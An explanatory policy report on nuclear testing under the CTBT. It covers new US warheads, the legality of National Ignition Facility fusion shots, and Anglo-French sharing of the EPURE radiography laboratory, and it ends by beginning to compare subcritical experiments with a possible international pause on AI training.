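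The W93 is the most openly new of these weapons. According to Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026), the Navy describes the warhead and its reentry body as the first such programme the United States has started in nearly four decades. It entered engineering development this year. In 2024, NNSA estimated its cost at $27.6 billion over 25 years, $4.7 billion more than a year earlier. The W93 will at first supplement the existing submarine warheads, not simply replace worn-out ones. Yet the Energy Department says its key nuclear components will follow "currently deployed and previously tested nuclear designs", and that certifying it will require no explosive test. The half of Obama's rule that required tested designs has therefore outlived his policy, apparently because the laboratories need it.

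### What Russia and China have changed

Most of what outsiders know about Russian and Chinese modernisation concerns missiles, submarines and aircraft. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons with newer ones, including the Yars missile and the Avangard hypersonic glider. Russia has also tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which it says flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

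China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, roughly 20 more than a year earlier. It also had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it has put longer-range missiles on its submarines.

These are large gains in military capability, and none requires a nuclear explosion. Engineers can fit a proven warhead to a new missile by adapting its casing, electronics and mountings. It is much harder to establish whether the nuclear explosives inside are new. Russia has reportedly introduced lighter warheads, but experts disagree about whether it could have designed them without tests. China discloses almost nothing about its warheads.

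### Why a large archive of tests is an advantage

Without new tests, designers depend on computer models, which they can trust most when a new design lies between designs they have already tested. More past tests generally give them a wider range to work within. The United States has conducted the most tests, 1,030, or 1,054 including those it ran jointly with Britain. The Soviet Union conducted 715 and China 45.

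The National Research Council concluded that under a test ban, states can confidently deploy only designs that fall within the range of what they have tested. The same permission is therefore worth very different amounts:

| Who | What it can probably do without nuclear tests | What would take tests of several kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| A country that has never tested | Build a simple, bulky fission weapon, if it can get the fissile material | A modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon |
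| Russia and China | Maintain their weapons and modify them within the range of past tests | New types of strategic weapon outside that range |
| The United States | The same, over a wider range of designs | Advanced concepts that it studied during the testing era but never finished |

The council also judged that Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield weapons for use near its borders, based on past designs and without testing, and that the United States could very probably respond in kind from its own test experience. The W76-2 confirmed the second judgment seven years later.

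France shows how a country with fewer tests can prepare for a ban by first collecting the test data it expects to need. It conducted its last series in 1995 and 1996, just before signing the treaty, and used it to validate what it called a "robust warhead", a design meant to tolerate small differences in manufacture. The French government said in 2008 that it could not guarantee identical copies of its older warheads without testing, so new ones would follow the robust design.

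The zero-yield standard also widens the American advantage by banning hydronuclear tests. American scientists used these tests only to check safety. According to the National Research Council, Soviet scientists ran about 40 very small chain-reaction experiments between 1958 and 1963 to learn how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. The council therefore thought that hydronuclear tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, but would have limited value for the United States, which has better instruments. It doubted that the tests would give Russia new strategic capabilities.

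This advantage is also a reason for the United States to keep the ban. The Foreign Service Journal argued in 2026 that the United States has less to gain from renewed testing than any other nuclear-armed country. New tests would let Russia, and especially China, fill gaps that the United States filled decades ago.

### Did the ban slow new designs?

The long pause in American warhead design is weaker evidence than it seems that the testing halt prevented new weapons, because the United States might have designed few in these years even if testing had been legal. The B90, which was the last new bomb to receive its own number until 2026, was cancelled in September 1991, a year before the halt, because the Cold War was ending. Congress stopped an earth-penetrating bomb by 2005 and the replacement warhead soon afterwards, chiefly for political reasons. The National Research Council found that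 the advanced concepts of the testing era had stayed on paper mainly because the military never established a requirement for them.

Decisions about new warheads are stronger evidence. France gave up copying its old warheads and settled on one it had just validated. American officials chose between two replacement warheads largely by which one they could certify without a test, and the W93 must stay close to tested designs for the same reason. The council judged that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could trust a strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect those tests. No such series is publicly known. Even the highest yield estimates for the alleged Chinese test of 2020 are only about a kiloton.

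This evidence suggests that the ban has kept the established nuclear powers to explosive designs close to those they had tested by 1996, but has done little to slow improvements to the weapons built around them. It has only partly met the goal, stated in its preamble, of constraining "qualitative improvement".

The next American bomb will probably fit the same pattern. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed $77 million for a weapon called the B94. In *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, Trevithick (2026) thinks it is a planned bomb for deeply buried targets. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* points to hints of two more new weapons in the same NNSA budget request. A bunker-buster need not contain a new nuclear explosive. In the 1990s, after it had stopped testing, the United States made its existing one, the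 B61-11, by putting the explosive from an older bomb into a stronger case. Frankel and colleagues expect that the laboratories could develop simple or previously tested designs without any nuclear explosion, and that even a specialised new design would not need one for years.

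## Is the National Ignition Facility energy research or weapons research?

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is mainly a weapons research facility, though energy researchers and astronomers use it too. The Department of Energy built it to study thermonuclear explosions without nuclear tests, and NNSA funds it from the weapons budget. Its most powerful shot released about as much nuclear energy as the largest hydronuclear test, a type of test the CTBT forbids. The US government maintains that the treaty allows the laser shots.

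Energy and weapons research were mixed from the start. Arjun Makhijani's *Reflections on the thermonuclear ignition at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory* (2022) traces the idea behind the facility to 1957, when Edward Teller proposed generating electricity by setting off megaton bombs in a huge underground cavity. That led John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist, to look for a way to produce what he later described as "a fusion explosion without a fission explosion".

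### How the laser ignites a capsule

The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in large numbers only when the fuel is extremely hot and dense. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, outlined the method at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), and Jones, Kidder and von Hippel (1998), in *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT*, give typical densities and temperatures. A shot goes like this:

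1. The laser sends 192 beams into a gold can the size of a pencil eraser.
2. The can converts the light into X-rays and becomes a very hot oven.
3. The X-rays heat the outside of a tiny diamond capsule that holds the fuel. The surface blows off, which drives the rest of the capsule inwards at more than 300 kilometres per second.
4. The centre of the fuel passes 100 million degrees Celsius and begins to fuse. The energy it releases heats the fuel around it, so the burn spreads outwards.
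5. In less than a ten-billionth of a second the capsule flies apart and the reaction stops.

Nuckolls first estimated that 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. Livermore eventually needed about two million.

### What weapon designers learn from it

In a warhead, X-rays from the primary compress the secondary. NIF does something similar on a very small scale, with a laser in place of the primary. *Inertial Confinement Fusion R&D and Nuclear Proliferation* (Goldston and Glaser, 2011) lists what weapon scientists hoped to measure: how dense materials become under extreme pressure, how easily X-rays pass through them, and how instabilities mix one layer into another. Designers need these measurements for their computer models.

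The facility was useful for weapons work before it achieved ignition. According to the National Academies' *Relevance of the National Ignition Facility to Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, it would also attract and train people with weapons skills and help check computer codes.

NIF's recent work is closer to actual warheads. Brunton (2026), who directs the facility, reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that NIF has carried out its first experiment on weapons-grade plutonium. Livermore also used an ignition shot to help certify that the new W87-1 warhead can survive a hostile environment, such as the radiation from another nuclear explosion. Brunton calls the W87-1 shot the first experiment of its kind.

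Makhijani and Zerriffi argued in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998) that the United States did not need NIF to keep its existing warheads safe or reliable. The W87-1 shot doesn't refute their claim, because that warhead is newly manufactured.

### What it offers fusion power

A power plant based on this method would use the same kind of implosion, so every improvement in the energy released also interests energy researchers. But NIF is very far from a prototype power plant. After the first ignition, Makhijani estimated that a plant would need about ten shots a second instead of one a day, and at least 500 times more energy out for each unit put in. Together, these amount to an improvement of more than 400 million times. The 2025 record reduced the factor of 500 to a little under 200 but did not change the firing rate. A plant would also need cheap targets, and the diamond capsules took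 months of labour to make.

### Who pays and who may use it

NNSA's inertial confinement fusion programme funds the National Ignition Facility. The programme belongs to the same research category of the weapons budget as subcritical experiments. In inertial confinement fusion, the fuel fuses only for as long as its own inertia holds it together.

Outsiders can propose experiments too. Brunton lists eight open science projects for 2026, on subjects such as white dwarf stars, matter around black holes and the formation of heavy elements. University researchers lead six of them, including one at Imperial College London, and Livermore staff lead the other two. Students and industrial partners also attend the annual users' meeting (Evangelista 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*).

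Brunton does not say how many shots go to weapons, fusion and open science. A strict division would be somewhat artificial, because one ignition shot can both test a weapons code and help power engineers learn how to get more energy from a capsule.

The Energy Department faced this problem in 1995, when a draft study estimated that about 80 percent of NIF experiments could be open to international collaboration on peaceful research. In comments on the draft, the Natural Resources Defense Council replied that the figure measured only how much of the programme the department had declassified, and asked whether declassifying the rest would make all the work peaceful. The objection is sound, because an unclassified measurement can still be useful to a weapon designer.

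### From ignition to the current record

On 5 December 2022 NIF became the first laboratory facility to get more energy from fusion than its laser delivered to the target. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. These figures exclude the much larger amount of electricity needed to run the laser.

The yield rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. Livermore then improved the capsule by gradually varying the amount of a trace element across its wall, which appears to make the implosion more tolerant of unwanted mixing. The new capsule released 5 megajoules in its first successful shot, in early 2025. A repeat on 7 April 2025, with a better-made target and better laser delivery, released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026).

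That is still the highest yield publicly reported. The laser has been running below full power because debris from the shots damaged its optics more than Livermore expected. By February 2026 the laboratory had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. It planned to return to 2.05 that summer and consider 2.2 in the 2027 fiscal year. Brunton blames delays in maintenance funding.

In April 2026 NNSA approved an upgrade to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules. Livermore expects yields above 30 megajoules once the upgraded laser starts operating in 2032, if Congress funds it. NNSA justified the project mainly by the needs of the weapons stockpile rather than by energy research. Livermore hopes for a successor in the 2040s with yields above 200 megajoules, which Brunton says would "close stockpile capability gaps".

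### The same energy as a forbidden test

Jones and von Hippel put the energy of the largest hydronuclear test, equal to 4 lb of TNT, at 8.4 megajoules. The standard conversion for TNT gives 7.6 megajoules. The National Ignition Facility's 2025 shot exceeded both figures.

| Laser experiment | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Multiple of the largest hydronuclear test (8.4 MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
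| First ignition, December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 0.4 |
| Record, April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Upgraded NIF, from 2032 | 2.6 | over 30 | over 3.6 |
| Possible successor, 2040s | Undecided | over 200 | over 24 |

The record shot also released nearly 30 million times as much nuclear energy as the most ambitious subcritical experiment planned for Nevada. Yield therefore cannot explain why the United States considers some experiments legal and others illegal.

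However, a hydronuclear test can accidentally become a far larger explosion, while the small amount of fuel in a laser target limits its yield. By Makhijani's account, the capsule in the 2022 shot burned only about 4 percent of its fuel. Burning all of it would have released about 80 megajoules, the energy of 19 kg of TNT. The laser building is also the size of three football fields, so nobody could deliver the device as a weapon.

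### The legal case for laser fusion

The American argument dates from 1975, two decades before the CTBT. At a conference to review the NPT, Switzerland asked how the treaty applied to laser fusion. The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any "nuclear explosive device". The United States answered that the ban did not cover reactions that lasers or particle beams set off in millimetre-sized pellets, provided a suitable vessel contained the energy without being destroyed.

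Other governments apparently raised little objection, and laser fusion research spread to Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons. In *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT*, Jones and von Hippel (1998) point out that the American answer assumed, without saying so, that nobody would be able to make such a laser or particle accelerator small enough to fit on a missile or in a bomber.

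The Clinton administration applied the same reasoning to the CTBT. In its analysis of *Article I*, sent to the Senate in 1997, it quoted the 1975 statement and concluded that energy releases at NIF "are not considered nuclear explosions". Germany had stated when it signed the treaty that nothing in it should hinder research on controlled fusion for economic use.

The timing also supports the American case. The Energy Department published a study of NIF in December 1995, eight months before the negotiations ended, so other governments could learn what it planned to build. The conference did not adopt India's definition, which would have banned such work. States that later signed the treaty had little reason to be surprised when the United States went ahead with the laser.

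### The legal case against it

Makhijani and Zerriffi reply that the 1975 statement concerned the NPT, which restricts who may have explosive devices, whereas the CTBT bans explosions, including peaceful ones. Showing that something is not an explosive device therefore does not show that it isn't an explosion. Makhijani and Zerriffi also point out that the United States described laser fusion in 1975 as "contained explosions".

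The wording of the test ban supports the argument that it covers small fusion explosions. In its 1997 letter submitting the treaty, the State Department wrote that the treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion "however small". The negotiators had also rejected an exemption for fission explosions of up to 4 lb of TNT equivalent. Makhijani and Zerriffi conclude that "there is no technical basis" for excluding fusion explosions of the same size from the ban.

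The 1975 statement was also more cautious than the 1997 analysis suggests. The statement, which Jones and von Hippel reprint in full, limits its conclusion to "our present understanding" of a technology "still at an early stage of research", but the analysis omits that passage. Laser fusion has since reached yields of several megajoules, so quoting the statement is not enough to support its original reasoning.

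#### Where would the line be?

Fusion has no exact equivalent of criticality, the dividing line for fission experiments. Makhijani and Zerriffi considered two substitutes:

- **A self-spreading burn.** This is physically closest to criticality, but it is hard to measure and can start at different yields in different devices. Scientists expected it at NIF when fusion released about 0.3 times the laser energy.
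- **A gain of one.** The fusion energy equals the energy that the laser or other driver delivers. This is much easier to check, and Makhijani and Zerriffi chose it as a minimum standard.

By their standard, the December 2022 shot was an illegal nuclear explosion. They conceded that any definition would be somewhat arbitrary. Theirs would, oddly, allow a larger laser to produce more fusion energy than a smaller one, as long as each produced less energy than it put in. They therefore also proposed limiting every explosive fusion experiment to 10¹⁴ neutrons. The 2025 record shot produced about 3 × 10¹⁸, or 30,000 times as many.

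The Energy Department has not explained what it counts as a nuclear explosion. In response to a letter from Senator Tom Harkin in 1999, it stated that "NIF experiments are not nuclear explosions". According to Makhijani, it avoided the question of whether an energy release equal to 10 lb of TNT would count as a nuclear explosion. Experiments with the upgraded laser should release more than that.

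#### How strong is the objection?

John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group that favours disarmament, has no doubt that ignition is a nuclear explosion, but concedes that critics are "not in a strong position" to claim an indisputable violation. *Nuclear Fusion "Breakthrough"?* (Burroughs, 2023) suggests the confidential negotiating record may show that other governments accepted the American reading, or that Washington reached an understanding with important allies. If the treaty were in force, its members could discuss the question at a conference or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

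Although the critics' reading of the words "any other nuclear explosion" is more convincing, the United States has better evidence of what governments were prepared to accept, and on balance the laser shots are probably lawful. The most convincing reason is that nobody can turn the apparatus into a weapon, as Jones and von Hippel pointed out. The American analysis never states this as a rule.

### Fusion without lasers

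That missing rule matters more for other kinds of fusion experiments. The American analysis permits inertial confinement fusion "and similar experiments" but does not define "similar". Jones, Kidder and von Hippel report that officials could not agree on what qualified. The weapons laboratories argued that if the treaty allowed small laser-driven fusion explosions, it should also allow ones with simpler and cheaper drivers. Arms control officials worried that some of those drivers might be portable.

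The example that most concerned Jones and colleagues was magnetised target fusion, which Los Alamos was studying with the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov. A magnetic field would crush a metal shell around hot fuel, and chemical explosives could supply the electric current for the field. They estimated that a complete device might weigh 3 tons and release the energy of 0.25 to 2.5 tons of TNT, so its blast would be no greater than that of the same weight of ordinary explosive. But its neutrons could kill people in the open up to 200–500 metres away, an area comparable to that of a nerve gas warhead.

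Nobody had carried out the full experiment, and Jones and colleagues saw no immediate danger of a useful weapon. As a precaution, they proposed banning tritium from any fusion experiment driven directly or indirectly by chemical explosives. Deuterium alone produces enough neutrons for measurements but is very hard to ignite. The ban would not affect NIF but would restrict the experiments that most resemble weapons.

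Private companies are now working near the same boundary. In August 2026 NNSA signed an agreement to collaborate with Pacific Fusion, which was starting work on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque. The company plans to compress its fuel with powerful electric pulses. The 1975 statement does not mention this method, but the American analysis of the CTBT lists pulsed-power experiments as permitted. The equipment is far too bulky for a weapon, but a company that wants to sell electricity has a strong incentive to seek the highest yield it can get.

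### Could the laser help other countries build bombs?

A member of Congress asked the Energy Department whether NIF would help or hinder efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation* (1995), the department concluded that the technical risks were "manageable" and that the facility supported American policy. Its main reason, which Goldston and Glaser quote, was that unclassified results from NIF would be "of very limited utility to proliferators" without data from nuclear tests.

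NRDC had objected that the draft treated the laser as dangerous mainly in countries that already had simple fission weapons. NRDC argued that a country such as Japan could use fusion research to maintain a group of experts who could quickly design thermonuclear weapons if the government wanted them. The United States openly valued NIF for preserving the same skills.

Goldston and Glaser, both at Princeton, found two further gaps in the review in 2011. First, it covered only one laser, under American control, but other countries could build their own and might not classify data that the United States keeps secret. Before 1979, for example, the United States classified the use of X-rays to compress fusion fuel, although fusion scientists abroad already knew about it. Second, the review relied on the difficulty of designing advanced warheads without nuclear tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea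 have all tested since the review, and cheap computers could help a country learn more from each test.

Goldston and Glaser did not claim to know how large the risk was, and they wanted a new review by intelligence officials and independent scientists as well as the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) later included a chapter on how a fusion power plant might help its host country improve nuclear weapons. The 1995 conclusion is probably still right about a country trying to build its first bomb, because such a country would need plutonium or enriched uranium long before it needed data from a laser. The conclusion is less reassuring about a country that already has a bomb and wants one small enough for a long-range missile.

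### Lasers in France, China and Russia

France's Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is the closest equivalent to NIF and has the same main purpose. France planned it as part of its programme for maintaining warheads without tests. The French atomic energy commission said in 2010 that it would pursue fusion power only by shining lasers directly on the fuel capsule, without the X-ray step that resembles the process in a warhead. Goldston and Glaser doubt that this restriction is enough, because the same lasers could fire at targets that use the X-ray step.

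China and Russia have also based their largest fusion lasers at weapons centres, in Mianyang and Sarov. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute writes that China is building fusion facilities to improve weapons simulation and future designs. She may be right, but a Chinese analyst could use NNSA's announcements to write much the same about NIF. The governments differ mainly in how much they disclose. Livermore publishes its record yields, names its outside users and describes its breakdowns, while China and Russia say much less about what their lasers achieve.

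### Does mixed use reassure rivals?

Letting outside scientists use NIF and publishing its yields probably reassures other countries a little about the facility and hardly at all about the weapons. Visiting scientists can see that NIF is a working laser that produces real astrophysics, and foreign experts can use the published yields to check that the results are plausible. None of this shows what the classified shots are for. Jones, Kidder and von Hippel reported in 1998 that the stewardship programme had raised concern abroad that the United States would go on developing new weapons without tests. Makhijani and Zerriffi wrote that worries about NIF and similar programmes were one reason India refused to sign the test ban treaty.

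NIF did more to reassure the American weapons laboratories. According to Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, the laboratories accepted the test ban in exchange for a stewardship programme then costing $4.5 billion a year, of which NIF was a prominent part. In that sense, NIF helped make it politically possible for the United States to accept the ban.

Officials openly state NIF's military purpose, so its civilian uses have not hidden it. The prospect of fusion energy has mostly served to make the project more popular. Makhijani recalls that talk of fusion power and the study of stars increased as ignition was repeatedly delayed. A civilian label could conceal more in a country that publishes little or officially has no weapons programme.

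Burroughs proposes completely separating fusion energy research from weapons work, both within countries and internationally. That would make a laboratory's purpose easier to judge, but a purely civilian laser would still produce knowledge that a weapon designer could use, because the physics would be the same. Makhijani and Zerriffi point out that this kind of fusion power, unlike fission reactors, requires nuclear explosions.

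## What do Britain and France gain by sharing weapons laboratories, and whom does it reassure?

Britain and France get better X-ray machines than either had alone, probably for less money, and each gets a limited view of the other's warhead experiments. Russia, China and the states without nuclear weapons learn almost nothing from the arrangement. The main shared facility is EPURE, a laboratory at Valduc in Burgundy where both countries X-ray metal as explosives crush it. They built it under a treaty, usually called the Teutates treaty, that David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy signed in London on 2 November 2010.

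### X-raying metal as it implodes

Scientists call these experiments hydrodynamic because metal under enough pressure flows like a fluid. A crew seals a mock warhead core inside a strong vessel, conventional explosive compresses it, and an X-ray machine takes a picture at a chosen instant. The French atomic energy commission describes its first machine, AIRIX, in CEA's *10 Years of Cooperation Between France and the UK* (2020):

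1. An injector fires a pulse of electrons lasting 60 billionths of a second.
2. A line of 64 accelerating cells raises their energy from 4 to 20 million electronvolts.
3. Coils focus the beam onto a small spot of tantalum, a heavy metal, which converts some of the energy into X-rays.
4. The X-rays cross the imploding device, and a camera on the far side records how many get through.

According to CEA, the beam has a power of 40 billion watts, but the pulse is so short that it delivers only about 2,400 joules, roughly what a kettle uses in a second. The flash must come within 3 billionths of a second of the planned moment, and crews spend several weeks preparing the machine for each shot.

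The exposure has to be short because the metal moves fast. CEA gives speeds of "thousands of kilometres per second", which must be a mistake for metres per second. At 3,000 metres a second, the metal moves about a fifth of a millimetre during the flash. At 1,000 kilometres a second, it would move 6 centimetres and the picture would be badly blurred.

Analysts work out densities from how much the X-rays fade. In the simplest case,

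I = I₀e^(−μm)

*I₀* is the intensity that would reach the camera with nothing in the way, *I* is the intensity that does reach it, *m* is the mass per unit area along the ray's path, and μ depends on the material and the X-ray energy. Weapons laboratories want such powerful machines because intensity falls exponentially as *m* increases, which makes the moment of greatest compression, the one that interests designers most, the hardest to photograph. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 gets through the middle of a solid metal ball. If explosives squeeze the ball to 80 percent of its radius, X-rays along that path meet 56 percent more mass per unit area, and only about one in 1.8 million gets through.

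AIRIX takes one picture from one direction, so analysts have to assume a good deal about the sides they can't see. With three machines, a crew can photograph the device from three angles at once or at three successive moments.

### How Valduc differs from Nevada

The Americans use plutonium in their experiments, and the laboratories France and Britain share are not all restricted to substitute metals. CEA acknowledges that some experiments at EPURE "may use fissile material (plutonium)", in amounts "much too small to generate any nuclear yield". The treaty bans fissile material only at the Aldermaston centre.

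A shot at Valduc that uses explosives to drive plutonium is therefore a subcritical experiment by the usual definition, although CEA calls it a physics experiment. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues named only the United States, Russia and China as countries that allegedly carry out subcritical experiments. Based on CEA's description, France and perhaps Britain may also belong on that list.

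The Los Alamos and EPURE experiments differ mainly in how close the plutonium comes to a chain reaction. Los Alamos uses "weapons-relevant quantities" deep underground, and its planned shots would bring *k* to about 0.95. EPURE is an ordinary laboratory complex on the surface, and a sufficiently small piece of plutonium can't go critical however hard the explosive squeezes it. If CEA's account of the quantities is right, the experiments are well inside the zero-yield standard, but nobody outside the two governments can check the quantities.

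### What the treaty provides

The *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2012) commits Britain and France to cooperate on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, stockpile certification and countering nuclear terrorism. Experiments take place at EPURE. A Technology Development Centre at Aldermaston, the main British weapons laboratory, was to develop X-ray machines and instruments for it.

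Each facility has a planned life of 50 years, including design and dismantling. France paid for the first phase of EPURE and Britain paid for the Aldermaston centre. The two countries were due to split the joint costs equally from January 2015, except for work that serves only one country's programme.

Britain may conduct all the trials it needs at EPURE "without scrutiny from the French Republic", and France has the same freedom from British scrutiny. Only a country's own staff work in its area of the site. Safety is an exception to this secrecy, and inspectors from both countries carry out joint safety inspections. The British nuclear regulator must also confirm that British trials follow the site's approved rules, and France must ensure the same for its own trials. Debris from a British trial normally goes back to Britain.

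These walls probably exist partly because British warhead work draws on information from the United States, which Britain can't freely share with France. The Teutates treaty leaves each country's other nuclear agreements unchanged.

### Construction, delays and cost

France had decided to build such a facility in 2008, according to a talk by CEA's Vermare (2019). Britain had been planning its own, called Hydrus. *UK-France Nuclear Weapons Coop* (2010), a post on Arms Control Wonk, predicted that EPURE would replace both AIRIX and Hydrus. EPURE did replace Hydrus, but France moved AIRIX to Valduc and made it EPURE's first machine.

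| Step | Date in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First X-ray machine (AIRIX) | 2014 | First French experiment in October 2014 |
| British assembly buildings | 2016 | Ready in 2019 |
| Second X-ray machine | 2019 | In use since 2023 |
| Third X-ray machine | 2022 | First X-rays in November 2024 |
| Second firing point | 2022 | Absent from CEA's 2020 plan of the finished site |

The partners expected the British-supplied machine, MERLIN, to be the second in service, but a new French machine entered service before it. Engineers had tested MERLIN at Aldermaston from 2015 to early 2019 and then taken it apart for the move to France. *Performances of a dual-axis radiographic diagnostic for hydrotest*, a 2025 conference abstract, described EPURE that June as having two working machines, both of the AIRIX type. MERLIN had produced X-rays seven months earlier but was evidently not yet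 in routine use.

France had carried out more than ten experiments by November 2020, when CEA wrote that the first British one could "now go ahead". By May 2025 both countries were experimenting there, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025). Britain's first experiment came at least six years after France's.

CEA says that sharing has "significantly reduced costs". That is plausible, since two countries with similar needs are paying for one building, but the public can't check it. In September 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard refused to give parliament a cost estimate for the programme, saying that publishing one would harm international relations. Quin (2021), in *AWE Aldermaston*, did tell parliament that cancelling Hydrus had cost £117.7 million in write-offs, while components worth another £71 million went into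 the joint project.

Britain has also kept some of this work at home. It is developing a firing point at Aldermaston as part of the same programme. The technology centre it built there for Teutates is being repurposed, barely a decade into its planned 50-year life.

### Sharing with the United States in Nevada

Britain has also taken part in at least two American subcritical experiments, Vito in February 2002 and Krakatau in February 2006. Its scientists knew the Nevada site well, because Britain had carried out 24 joint nuclear tests there with the United States by 1991.

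British and American scientists worked more closely in Nevada, on a common experiment, than Britain and France do at Valduc, where they share a machine but keep their results separate. The Nevada work took place under a 1958 agreement that lets the British and American governments exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. In November 2024 the two governments removed a requirement to renew some of the agreement's provisions every ten years. The Ministry of Defence promised to keep parliament informed through its annual updates, but left the Nevada experiments out of the 2025 edition.

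British participants were well placed to judge whether the plutonium in those two shots stayed subcritical, so they are the closest the American programme has had to foreign witnesses. Russia would give their word little weight, because Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and its next warhead, Astraea, has the same Mk7 designation as the reentry body for the American W93.

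### Closer cooperation since 2025

On 10 July 2025 the British and French governments stated in their *Northwood Declaration* that their nuclear forces were independent but "can be coordinated". According to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), France had never before publicly said that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone, and Britain had never publicly considered doing so with any country except the United States. In a companion text, the two governments promised more joint nuclear research and greater use of each other's facilities.

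The promise about facilities has begun to take effect. On 10 November 2026 a joint steering group agreed to start "reciprocal use of sovereign trials facilities", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026), though the governments did not name the facilities. The agreement goes further than Teutates in one respect, because each country will now admit the other to sites it had kept for itself, whereas EPURE was built for both.

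### What each side can see

Despite the phrase "without scrutiny", the joint crews at EPURE learn something about each other's work. Mixed teams run the first X-ray machine, the control centre, the schedule and radiation protection. A French engineer therefore knows roughly when Britain fires a shot and how the crew has set up the beam, but not what the British device looks like or what the X-ray image shows. The French facility manager can inspect the British rooms if Britain agrees and its senior manager comes along.

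Sharing a building at Valduc gives Britain and France a way to check each other's compliance with the test ban, though the treaty does not mention it. Radiation staff from both countries could hardly miss the burst of neutrons from a hydronuclear test there, so either ally would probably find out if the other ran one. However, neither seems to have suspected the other of wanting to.

Other countries get only public information. CEA has published the energy and pulse length of its machines, which is more than Russia or China discloses about comparable equipment. But its count of "more than ten" French experiments doesn't separate those with plutonium from those without, so a Russian analyst can't use it to rule anything out. British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026) complains that even members of parliament get little information from the Ministry of Defence about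 Britain's nuclear programmes, and that disclosure may have become worse under the present government. DNE is the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the network of organisations that runs the British arsenal.

Closer cooperation may well make rivals more uneasy. In October 2026 British fighters joined a French nuclear exercise for the first time, and China Military Online's *First-ever UK-France joint nuclear exercise reflects Europe's security anxiety* (2026) described it as a shift from "paper commitments to practical operations". The article's complaint was about aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence of how China views the laboratories. But the steering group announced the exchange of trials facilities in the same statement that praised the exercise, and a foreign reader would naturally connect the two.

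EPURE could still be useful to people who want inspections at test sites, because it shows two nuclear powers using the same instruments while hiding their weapon designs from each other, which is much of what a visit by foreign inspectors would require. The hard part would be trusting the equipment, since rivals would have to prove to each other that nobody had hidden a sensor in the shared camera, which allies can assume.

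### Does the treaty entrench both arsenals?

Opponents of nuclear weapons object that two countries with a legal duty to pursue disarmament have committed themselves to a weapons laboratory until about 2060. The work has also gone beyond maintaining old warheads. The Ministry of Defence says EPURE will play "an important role" in developing Astraea, which it calls the first British warhead developed since underground tests ended.

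The governments reply that the laboratory allows them to do without nuclear tests. Both ratified the CTBT in 1998. In the preamble to their bilateral treaty, they reaffirm their obligations under the NPT and say they will keep only a "minimum credible nuclear capability". In their 2010 summit declaration, which the Atlantic Council reproduced, they promised "full compliance with our international obligations". The Ministry of Defence says Britain still wants a world without nuclear weapons but will keep its own for as long as the security situation requires.

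Britain and France have the better legal case. The NPT requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and does not forbid laboratories in the meantime. The exit clause in their own treaty also helps them. Since the second phase received final approval, a country that wants to leave has had to give ten years' notice, or only one year's if a later treaty conflicts with the Anglo-French one. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would presumably count as a conflicting treaty.

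The financial arrangements have the opposite effect. If France withdraws from EPURE before September 2036, Britain can reclaim all the capital it has invested there. By sharing the cost, each government has also weakened one of the few domestic arguments against keeping its weapons, which is that they are too expensive.

The treaty probably did not decide whether either country kept its nuclear weapons, since France had already chosen to build its facility and Britain was spending money on Hydrus. *UK and France sign landmark defence agreements* (2010), from the disarmament think tank BASIC, said it was too early to tell what the pact would lead to. Britain had announced warhead reductions two weeks before the signing, but in 2021 it abandoned them and raised its ceiling to 260 warheads.

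## How far does the comparison between nuclear experiments and AI research hold?

The nuclear case is a better guide to what could go wrong with an AI exemption than to how well inspectors could police one. Most of the differences between the two fields would make their work harder. The argument by analogy runs like this:

1. Both fields have a kind of development that governments forbid or might forbid. In one it is nuclear explosions, and in the other it is training more capable AI models.
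2. Both also need upkeep that resembles the forbidden work.
3. Rivals cannot see inside each other's facilities, so they struggle to tell upkeep from forbidden work.
4. Governments that halt AI development but exempt upkeep will therefore face the same disputes as they have over subcritical experiments.

### Do the premises hold?

No international agreement yet stops anyone from training a more capable AI model, though researchers have drafted some proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which several later papers build on, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research.

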